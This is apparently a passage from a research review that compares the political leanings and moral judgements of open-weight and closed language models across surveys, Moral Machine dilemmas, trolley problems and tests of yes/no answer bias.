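OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted. OpenAI also graded its own products, using its own model and its own standard of objectivity. The results are useful for comparing successive versions of ChatGPT, but they can't show how ChatGPT compares with other assistants.

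The best evidence that the lean extends beyond questionnaires comes from human readers. Westwood and colleagues (2025), whose survey Khetan and Khetan cite, asked more than 10,000 Americans to compare written answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants made about 180,000 judgements and saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Many Democrats agreed, so the result doesn't only reflect conservatives' dislike of the answers. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. However, perceived slant differs from a policy position, because a reader may react to a single word or a missing argument.

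Another approach is to check whether a model treats the two sides alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead.

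An AI judge scored each pair for how evenly the model used tone and framing. It also scored each answer for how directly it helped. Higher is better in both columns:

| Model | Even tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
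| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |

All of these models scored below half marks for even treatment. DeepSeek's open-weight model scored within the range of the closed ones, and the two versions of Grok were further apart than GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. A low score could reflect either a left-wing or a right-wing lean, because the scores measure only the size of the asymmetry. The second column averages all the answers, so it also doesn't show whether a model helped one side more.

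Phan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to treat both sides alike, using about 1,000 prompts. Its scores rose to 61.5% and 95.1%, both the highest in the comparison. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore make it more even-handed as well as more partisan.

Questionnaire scores may still predict poorly how a model performs on a specific task. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and found no significant relationship between a model's questionnaire scores and its errors. With only 26 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Together, these studies support the questionnaires' finding that models lean left of centre, but a model's exact coordinates don't predict how slanted its ordinary answers will be.

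### Model generations

These are some of the newest models in each of the main studies:

| Study | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 3 7B |
| Azzopardi and Moshfeghi | GPT-5 mini, Llama 4, Qwen3 |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Khetan and Khetan | GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.1 |
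| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Timoneda | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 |

All of them predate the leading assistants of December 2026. Timoneda's study used data from July 2026 but left out Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, because access to it would have ended before the experiment did.

Earlier results may not apply to newer releases. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that most developers' later models were further left by default but would also express a wider range of views.

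Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with conversations saved from Grok 3 five months earlier. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, its answers leaned towards the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers still leaned towards conservative users' views, but no longer towards liberal users' views. If refusals count as the midpoint, the two versions average 5.1 and 4.7, so an ordinary survey would have shown almost no change.

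## Everyday moral choices put to open and closed models

People also ask assistants about moral choices that political questionnaires don't cover, such as whether to report a colleague or break a promise. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put more than a thousand such choices to 28 models and found that several closed models gave very similar answers. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused the survey's scenarios and methods.

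### How the 2023 survey worked

Scherrer and colleagues based their scenarios on ten rules from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty". Each scenario describes a situation and offers two actions. In the 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better. A driver can slow down for a pedestrian, for example, or accelerate and hit them. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, neither action is clearly right. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help ending her life, and the respondent can refuse or assist.

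The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to expand the set. They generated the clear scenarios with GPT-4 and kept those in which at least two of three human annotators saw an obviously preferable action. The researchers also surveyed both OpenAI models, so the wording may have suited those two better than other models.

The researchers gave every model each scenario in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. One template asked for the letter A or B, another asked the model to repeat its chosen action, and the third asked it to answer yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. The researchers collected ten replies per form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones. Some closed models declined to answer at first, so the prompts told models not to decline. If a model still gave no valid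 reply to a form, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5.

### Undecided models and inconsistent ones

The action likelihood is the probability that a model picks a given action. Many different replies can express the same choice, so it is the total probability of all of them. In practice, Scherrer and colleagues estimated it from the share of sampled replies that chose the action. They then averaged it over the six question forms to get what they call the marginal action likelihood, p. A model's uncertainty is the entropy of p:

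H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With two actions, entropy is at most 1, for an even split. An 80/20 split gives about 0.72.

A model can have high entropy because it is split between answers under every wording of a question, or because its answer changes with the wording. To distinguish these cases, the researchers also averaged the entropy within each question form. They measured question-form consistency as 1 minus the average divergence between each form's answer probabilities and the average probabilities across forms. Total entropy therefore equals the average entropy within forms plus the inconsistency between them (1 minus the consistency).

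In this invented example, three models consider the mother's request. The second and third columns give the probability that each refuses to assist:

| Model | Refusal listed first | Refusal listed second | Average | Total entropy | Entropy within forms | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

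Models A and B have the same average and the same total entropy. But Model A is truly split, while Model B usually picks whichever action comes first. Only Model C has a clear preference about assisted suicide. A tester who used only the form that lists refusal first would think B and C agreed.

### What the models chose in 2023

On the clear scenarios, most models strongly favoured the commonsense action. Six of the smaller models were much less certain overall. Three, from OpenAI, gave confident answers that changed with the wording, while the other three, from Google and the BigScience project, were consistently unsure. Some scenarios also misled larger models. At least seven of the 28 strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck or take a shortcut in a marathon.

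The clear scenarios measure competence more than opinion, as do the scenarios Reblitz-Richardson used to test models after removing their refusals. The ambiguous ones show more about how models differ. Most models were uncertain on these, but seven had a clear preference in most cases, with an average split of about 80/20. Six of the seven were closed, and the exception was Google's open-weight Flan-T5 XL.

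### Why the closed models agreed

Scherrer and colleagues then checked whether the models agreed on the ambiguous scenarios. They kept only models that were fairly certain within each question form and fairly consistent between forms, correlated each pair's action likelihoods, and grouped the models that correlated most strongly. One cluster contained only closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere. The other contained all the open-weight models that passed the filter, plus two closed models from AI21 Labs.

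In the closed cluster, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 were especially alike. They all correlated with one another at 0.75 or more, and none correlated above 0.28 with any model in the other cluster. All four strongly preferred to refuse the dying mother's request. They also preferred to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would die.

Unstable answers could make the open-weight models look more different than they were, because random variation lowers correlations. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in two models' scores that are not random, then

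observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂).

Noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the two clusters. It can lower correlations substantially. Two models with a true correlation of 0.9 would appear to correlate at only 0.45 if half of the variation in each one's scores were random. But if only one model were noisy, about 90% of the variation in its scores would have to be random to reduce a correlation of 0.9 to 0.28. The filter for certainty and consistency should have removed models that noisy.

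The filter would not remove a weak model that misread a scenario the same way every time. The largest open-weight model in the survey had only 7.1 billion parameters, while several closed ones had an estimated 175 billion or more. The open-weight models had learned to follow instructions from collections of academic tasks, while most developers in the closed cluster had also trained their models on judgements about which answers were better. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that this preference training produced the agreement.

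The survey therefore can't separate the effect of publishing a model's weights from the effects of its size and training. AI21's models were closed but answered more like the open-weight ones, which suggests that access is not the cause. The open-weight models too were similar enough to form a cluster, so the results don't show that they disagreed among themselves. The very high agreement among four closed models is the firmer finding.

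### The same scenarios with newer models

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, some lightly reworded, to 22 models in November 2025. They used the same six question forms and again collected ten replies to each. The closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open-weight models ranged from Llama 2 7B to DeepSeek-V3.1.

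In every scenario, exactly one of the two actions broke the moral rule at stake. The table gives the average probability that a model chose that action, on the 108 scenarios that Sauter and Schirmer used to compare groups. The last column shows how often models were close to undecided, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Group | Models | Average probability of breaking the rule | Standard deviation across models | Near-even choices |
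|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Open-weight, all | 15 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 14% |
| Open-weight, under 10 billion parameters | 11 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Open-weight, 10–100 billion | 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Open-weight, over 100 billion | 2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 7% |

The four larger open-weight models were about as decisive as the closed ones, and the difference between the two groups came from the small open-weight models. This supports the suspicion that much of the uncertainty among open-weight models in 2023 came from their small size rather than their open weights.

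Size doesn't fully explain why the models chose differently. The two largest open-weight models, both from DeepSeek, were decisive but still broke the rule more often than the closed models did on average. Two models from one developer are weak evidence about open-weight models in general, but their higher average probably reflects actual choices rather than guesses.

The open-weight models' averages also varied more, with a standard deviation about one and a half times that of the closed models. Random variation between replies can't have caused this, because each average is based on 6,480 replies. Some of the difference could come from indecision, which pulls a model's average towards 0.5. The closed group also included only two developers, which left less room for variation.

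Changing the circumstances made most models more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. For example, a model was more likely to kill a gang leader to save hostages if the prompt spelled out the deaths this would prevent. Newer open-weight models were generally more sensitive to such changes than their predecessors, whereas newer closed models were less sensitive. Testing only one version of each scenario would not reveal this difference.

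Sauter and Schirmer also tested three models built from the same Mistral 7B base model: Mistral's own assistant, Hugging Face's Zephyr and the community-made OpenHermes 2.5. They used 20 scenarios to compare how each model's answers and people's answers changed with the circumstances. When the consequences became explicit, the correlation with people was 0.17 for Mistral's assistant, 0.54 for Zephyr and 0.52 for OpenHermes. When the scenario described someone's suffering, the correlations were −0.01, 0.22 and 0.61. Fine-tuning may therefore make derivatives of one base model weigh circumstances differently. But with only 20 scenarios, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, so most of these differences are uncertain.

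### Whether the closed cluster persists

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 clustering on current models. Sauter and Schirmer report averages for each group but no correlations between individual models, and two models with the same average can make opposite choices in the same scenario. Other studies suggest that leading closed assistants still agree closely, but that capable open-weight models can give similar answers.

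*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) measured agreement among five leading models on 100 scenarios using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude and GPT-5.5 had a kappa of about 0.84 with each other, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. Almost every other pair scored well above 0.5. Agreement differed sharply between easy and hard scenarios, so the overall kappa of 0.84 doesn't show how closely Claude and GPT-5.5 agree on difficult choices.

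In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the closed assistants Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts, averaged across pairs, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Each assistant agreed with the annotators 88% or 89% of the time, and the best open-weight model did so 86% of the time. Models and people also differed in the moral grounds they gave for their verdicts, which agreement rates do not measure.

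Older results don't divide neatly by access either. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) measured how often nine models chose an action that fitted each of six "moral foundations", broad concerns identified by psychologists. These are some of the results:

| Model | Access | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 95% | 82% | 62% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 95% | 76% | 53% | 82% |
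| Claude 3.5 | Closed | 88% | 71% | 37% | 69% |
| Claude 3 | Closed | 65% | 48% | 16% | 30% |

Llama was closer to GPT-4 than either Claude model was. Claude 3 scored lowest of the nine models on all six foundations, including care, so its scores may reflect a general tendency to avoid endorsing the proposed actions rather than different values.

Which models group together also depends on the task. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) clustered models by how acceptable they rated various behaviours in different countries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o joined other models only in the last stages and did not form a close pair.

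Newer closed models can also be unstable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested how models' decisions changed as a dilemma became more serious, using five paraphrases of each version. In one dilemma, an assistant could recommend a smart-home upgrade that became less worthwhile for the customer as its price rose. Most models recommended it less often at higher prices. GPT-5.4 also did so at first, but became more willing to recommend it at the highest price. The Llama and Mistral models hardly changed their answers, but this stability does not necessarily show better moral judgement, because it ignores the rising price.

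### Firmness in Chinese scenarios and debates

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would keep their choices when another model argued against them. They used 472 Chinese scenarios, which ChatGPT had generated from negative words in a Chinese moral dictionary. The models were the open-weight ChatGLM2 6B and three closed assistants: Baidu's Ernie, Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

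Each model chose between two actions and rated its certainty from 1 to 3. The researchers also asked directly whether each word described something moral, in both a positive and a negated form ("loud shouting" and "no loud shouting"). The third column shows how often a model judged the word immoral consistently across the two forms, and the fourth how often its judgement of the word matched its choice in the scenario:

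| Model | Access | Consistent across question forms | Word and scenario match | Highest certainty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 6B | Open-weight | 58% | 52% | 12% |
| Ernie | Closed | 53% | 42% | 3% |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | 68% | 68% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 84% | 77% | 52% |

For the debates, the researchers told a second model to defend the action that the first had rejected. After two rounds, the first model reconsidered its choice. Gemini and GPT-3.5 mostly kept their positions, while the two Chinese models were less firm. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, suggesting that Chinese texts favour moderation and Western texts favour definite choices.

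The experiment doesn't test that explanation against simpler ones. The Chinese models were also less consistent when nobody argued with them, so they may have held weaker positions or understood the questions less well. A model may also change its answer because it tends to agree with whoever spoke last. The certainty ratings are hard to compare because Ernie chose the middle rating 97% of the time, possibly out of habit. Whether a model is open or closed again predicts little, since the least consistent model was closed.

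Liu and colleagues also ranked the principles behind each model's choices and compared the models with 30 Chinese university students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini made the choices most similar to the students', but ChatGLM's ranking of principles was the closest to theirs. The rankings exclude low-certainty choices. Since ChatGLM gave its lowest certainty rating 43% of the time, its ranking could omit many of the scenarios on which it differed from the students.

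### Stated principles and stated actions

Models are more alike when they describe their principles than when they make choices. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models to rank five moral foundations. All eight put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last. Each open-weight model gave the same ranking as a closed one, with DeepSeek V3.1 matching GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick matching Claude Opus 4.1.

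All eight also said that a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. The scenario strongly favors that answer because the seller charges an extreme price and the husband has no lawful alternative, and models will have seen this famous dilemma in training. The models differed more when asked to divide $100 with someone who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Their offers ranged from $25 (Llama) to $57 (Gemini), and DeepSeek's $40 was well within the closed models' range. They also differed on dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. Small differences between models could be due to chance, and Neuman and colleagues recommend that future work repeat each prompt in fresh conversations.

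A model might also endorse a principle but say that it would act differently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested this with four closed and two open-weight models. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models answered three separate questions: whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would ("Do you report it in that situation?").

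Each question had 432 prompts, covering four levels of severity, four levels of closeness and 27 versions of each combination, and every model answered each prompt three times. On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and about as often that they would report. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was close to the witness. In one case, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but that people would not, because of loyalty.

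In all six models, open-weight and closed, stated actions therefore matched moral judgements but not predictions about people. The models agreed so closely about what was right that the test could hardly have detected a difference in values between the two groups. A more ambiguous case, such as a minor offence that would get a relative dismissed from their job, would leave more room for disagreement.

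The researchers checked the predictions about people against four annotators' judgements of 80 cases and found a strong correlation. But the annotators judged whether a case should be reported, not whether people do report such cases, so the predictions could be too pessimistic. The study also recorded only the models' answers about what they would do. An experiment that gave them a real means of reporting a crime would show whether their actions match those answers.

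## Life-and-death dilemmas put to open and closed models

Dilemmas about who should live can require weighing several considerations against one another, while everyday moral scenarios usually involve one rule, such as whether to keep a promise. The largest collection of human answers to life-and-death dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since given text versions of its scenarios to dozens of language models.

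### How the Moral Machine builds a profile

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) presents models with adapted scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The model has to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

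A program generates thousands of these scenarios and varies nine traits at random. Six describe the victims: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether they are pedestrians or passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

The effect of a trait is the share of groups with that trait that the model spares, minus the share of groups with the opposite trait that it spares. This is called the average marginal component effect. If a model spares the younger group in 700 of 1,000 scenarios that set a younger group against an older one, and spares the older group in the rest, the effect of youth is 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40. Because the other traits vary at random, younger groups should be passengers, or crossing illegally, about as often as older ones, so those traits should cancel out. In the human data, the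 effect of youth is about +0.5, which corresponds to sparing the younger group three times out of four.

The nine effects together form a preference profile. Researchers compare a model's profile with the human one by calculating

Distance = √(sum of (model's effect − human effect)² over the nine traits).

The table works through six of the traits for GPT-4, using rounded figures from a later study:

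| Trait spared | People | GPT-4 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Larger group | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.61, so these six traits alone put GPT-4 at a distance of about 0.78. On five of them, GPT-4's preference is in the same direction as people's but stronger.

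A model that chose at random would have an effect of zero on every trait. Its distance from the human profile would equal the length of that profile, about 1.1 on the rounded figures. A distance near 1.1 can therefore mean either that a model has unusual values or that it has no consistent preferences.

### The 52-model study of 2024

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave the scenarios to 52 models. The closed ones included OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1, Claude 3 and 3.5, and Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. The open-weight ones included Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Command R+. Laboratories have since replaced all of these, so the results describe older models, not current ones.

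The median distance from people was 0.9 for the closed models and 1.2 for the open-weight models, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). Open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9 and did not differ detectably from the closed models (p = 0.92), though there were few of them, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Among the open-weight models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (rank correlation −0.54). The gap between the groups therefore came from the small open-weight models, much as it did in Sauter and Schirmer's later test of everyday choices.

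Two models that are each 0.9 from people can be as much as 1.8 from each other, so equal distances don't mean equal values. The closed models differed sharply on some traits. The journal version, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), reports that Claude 3 Opus preferred to spare passengers (−0.4 on the pedestrian trait), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred to spare pedestrians (+0.5). People were nearly neutral, at +0.1.

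Updates could also reverse or remove a preference. Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians in about 15% of cases in version 001 (−0.7 on the same trait) and about 85% in version 002 (+0.7). In March 2023, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who obeyed the law (+0.7), but by June it was neutral. The developers are unlikely to have intended these changes, and users would have had no reason to expect them.

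### Vicuna beside Llama 2

The 2024 study also included Vicuna, a community derivative, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to the download page for *vicuna 7b v1.5*, LMSYS fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 base model on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Meta's own assistant, Llama 2 Chat, was trained from the same base model. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of two kinds of assistant training, but not the effect of altering a finished assistant.

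The models differ most clearly in whether they answer. Takemoto excluded the official 13-billion-parameter assistant, Llama 2 Chat, because it gave a valid answer to almost none of the scenarios. Vicuna 13B, a derivative of the same size, answered often enough for bin Ahmad and Takemoto to calculate a profile of its moral choices.

Llama 2 Chat 7B and Vicuna 7B can both be scored, but the official Llama model's profile is unreliable. Llama 2 Chat 7B gave valid answers to about 80% of the scenarios, and its preferences were at a distance of 1.1 from people's, as expected from random choices. It appeared to favour passengers and people of high status and, slightly, men and lawbreakers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced this profile almost exactly. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly every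 preference reversed. With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Any gap between its profile and Vicuna 7B's is therefore poor evidence that the two models have different values.

Oh and Demberg also found that the scenario generator had spread the traits unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favors one label can appear to have a moral preference. If Case 1 spared the younger group in 600 of 1,000 scenarios, a model that always answered "Case 1" would spare it 60% of the time and score +0.20 for youth without taking age into account. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models' preferences disappeared on several traits.

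They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements are invalid. This is convincing for Llama 2 7B, but less so for models like GPT-4, whose effects of 0.9 are too large for a moderate imbalance to produce. The 52-model study generated its scenarios by the same method, however, so its smaller effects are also doubtful.

### Model size and the open–closed gap

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 configurations with between 0.27 and 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting. The set included GPT and Claude as well as open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. If D is the distance from people and S the number of parameters, the best-fitting curve was

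D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger is about 21% less distant from people (10^(−0.10) = 0.79). Size accounted for half of the variation in this distance (R² = 0.50). Models that wrote out their reasoning first were closer to people, and this helped small models most. Release date made no detectable difference, though 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

This curve could explain the whole gap found in 2024. A fall from 1.2 to 0.9 requires a model (1.2 / 0.9)^10 ≈ 18 times larger. Many of the open-weight models in that study had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model 18 times larger would have roughly 125 to 160 billion, a plausible size for a closed assistant of the period.

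Nobody has directly tested whether open and closed models still differ after allowing for size. Takemoto did not include open or closed access in any of the statistical models. The sizes of the closed models are outside estimates, and Takemoto grouped GPT and Claude with some open-weight models in an "other" family. Once size was included, the differences between families were small, typically about 4% in distance, so a large effect of access is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

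The curve may also measure competence as much as values. One fitted model, which uses size alone, predicts a distance of about 1.1 for a language model with 8 billion parameters, the same as for a coin flip. It predicts 0.9 at 70 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. Larger models probably improve partly because they respond to the victims' traits instead of to labels and positions. PaLM 2, a closed Google model in the 2023 study, tended to spare the smaller group but often justified this by stating that fewer people would die, which looks more like misreading than a preference for more deaths.

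The distance between a model's answers and people's also varied less among the larger models. Takemoto suggests that large models may be converging on one moral profile, or that they may answer more consistently. Measuring the distances between models, instead of from each model to people, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Trolley problems under ten moral framings

In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone pulls a lever, which usually causes some other harm or loss. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 trolley problems from a public dataset with more than 100 million human votes. The system prompt described the model as an ethics expert and, in nine of its ten versions, named a moral outlook to follow. Each model answered each problem once under each version of the prompt, for a total of 3,780 answers.

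| Framing | Average share of "yes" (pull the lever) |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (the best overall consequences) | 82% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% |
| Altruism | 76% |
| Fairness | 67% |
| None (default) | 66% |
| Deontology (moral duties and rules) | 63% |
| Egoism | 61% |
| Safety first | 44% |
| Obedience to the law | 37% |
| Family loyalty | 31% |

The framing moved the average by 51 points. Under most framings no model would pay a bribe to save someone, but 75% would under the family loyalty framing, even though the bribe had nothing to do with family. Like Ko's system prompt about Taiwan, the framings test how readily models follow an instruction, not their default positions.

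Ding and colleagues also list each model's choices, including those of two open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and V3. All the models gave the same answer on 11 of the 27 problems, and on three more all but one agreed. Every model would sacrifice itself to save five people, which only 38% of human voters chose to do. None would pay a million-dollar bribe to save a rich man, although 56% of voters would. R1 and V3 differed from each other on seven problems, while R1 and the closed GPT-4o differed on four. Whether a model had public weights therefore did not predict which models it agreed with, although some of these differences could be chance, since each model gave one answer per problem.

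Open-weight models from different developers can also differ in how often they intervene in such dilemmas. Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues gave three classic trolley problems to Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Mistral intervened more often than people, Qwen intervened less, and Llama fell between them.

Ding and colleagues' results have two weaknesses. Some of the problems, as printed in the paper, offer no clear choice. One tells the respondent that they are a reincarnated being who will live forever and asks what they do, so a "yes" to pulling the lever is hard to interpret. "Yes" also always meant pulling the lever, so a tendency to answer "yes" would look like a preference for intervention.

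### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured how much a yes/no format distorts moral answers. The study used 20 dilemmas, including cases of assisted suicide, tyrannicide and redistribution. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. The study collected 1.35 million replies from ten closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations.

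When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", up to four things may have influenced it:

| Influence | Meaning | How Huang isolated it |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Which course the model favours | Numerical ratings of both courses, with no yes/no choice |
| Position | A pull towards the option printed first or last | Swapping "yes or no" with "no or yes" |
| Word | A pull towards the word "yes" or "no" | Asking "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" in both orders |
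| Verdict | A pull towards affirming whatever the question proposes | Replacing the words with letters and swapping their meanings |

All four measures run from −1 to +1. A positive stance score means the model favours the sacrifice or the broken rule. Positive scores on the other three mean a pull towards the first option, the word "yes" and an affirmative verdict, respectively. The last two measure separate parts of what most studies call acquiescence.

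Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning shows how the arithmetic works. With "yes" printed first, the contrast between the approve and oppose questions was −0.91, which means that the model nearly always answered "no" to both. Huang's components imply a contrast of −0.49 with "no" printed first. The average of the two is the word effect, −0.70. Half the difference between them is the position effect, −0.21. The table compares Sonnet 4.5, which had the largest apparent bias in the study, with two other models:

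| Model, without reasoning | Apparent yes/no bias | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose a particular word and a particular position on the page. It had no detectable tendency to reject proposals as such, since its verdict effect is indistinguishable from zero. Its yes/no figures use only 43% of the planned sets of replies, because the others contained at least one unreadable answer, but the yes/no effect is much too large to be sampling error.

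GPT-5.6 Luna would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions, yet it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict when it answered with letters. That result depends on how the tester reverses the question. The effect was +0.42 when Huang replaced "approve" with "oppose", but fell to +0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question.

Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 points towards zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but made no detectable difference to the word effect.

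The distortions matter most for dilemmas on which a model is close to undecided. Two models with the same weak stance could therefore appear to disagree completely on a single yes/no question. The distortions vary so much in size between models that no standard correction would remove them.

The numerical ratings were far more stable. Huang collected them in 24 forms, and a dilemma's rating typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, while ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 points of the two-point scale. The ratings also matched the models' free-text answers. Two judge models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 such answers, and across the dilemmas these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

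### Differences in values that remain

Once Huang measured stance by these ratings, most of the closed models ranked the dilemmas similarly. Excluding Gemini 3 Flash, two configurations shared on average 72% of the variation in their ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash shared only 20% with the others. These are some of the ratings, with each model at its highest tested reasoning setting:

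| Dilemma | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | −0.87 | −0.95 | −0.92 | −0.98 |
| Rwanda | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.73 | +0.99 |
| Operations | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.67 | +0.89 |
| Assisted suicide | +0.30 | +0.58 | +0.35 | +0.93 |
| Tyrannicide | +0.55 | +0.72 | +0.88 | +1.00 |

Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the sacrifice in the Rwanda and Operations dilemmas, where the other three models strongly opposed it. This is very unlikely to be an artefact, because the model's ratings stayed consistent when the scale was reversed and it also chose the sacrifice in free text. Its explanations relied on the total consequences, while those of the other models relied more on the rule against harming someone. Huang read only about 20 of the raw responses, all on the dilemmas with the largest reversals, so Gemini's reasons are less certain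 than the difference itself.

The models also had smaller disagreements. On one dilemma about an endowment, GPT-5.4 mini rated the cost–benefit course at +0.67 and GPT-5.5 rated it at −0.34. These two closed models come from the same developer, as do Gemini 3 Flash and Flash-Lite, which also differed, so knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's moral views.

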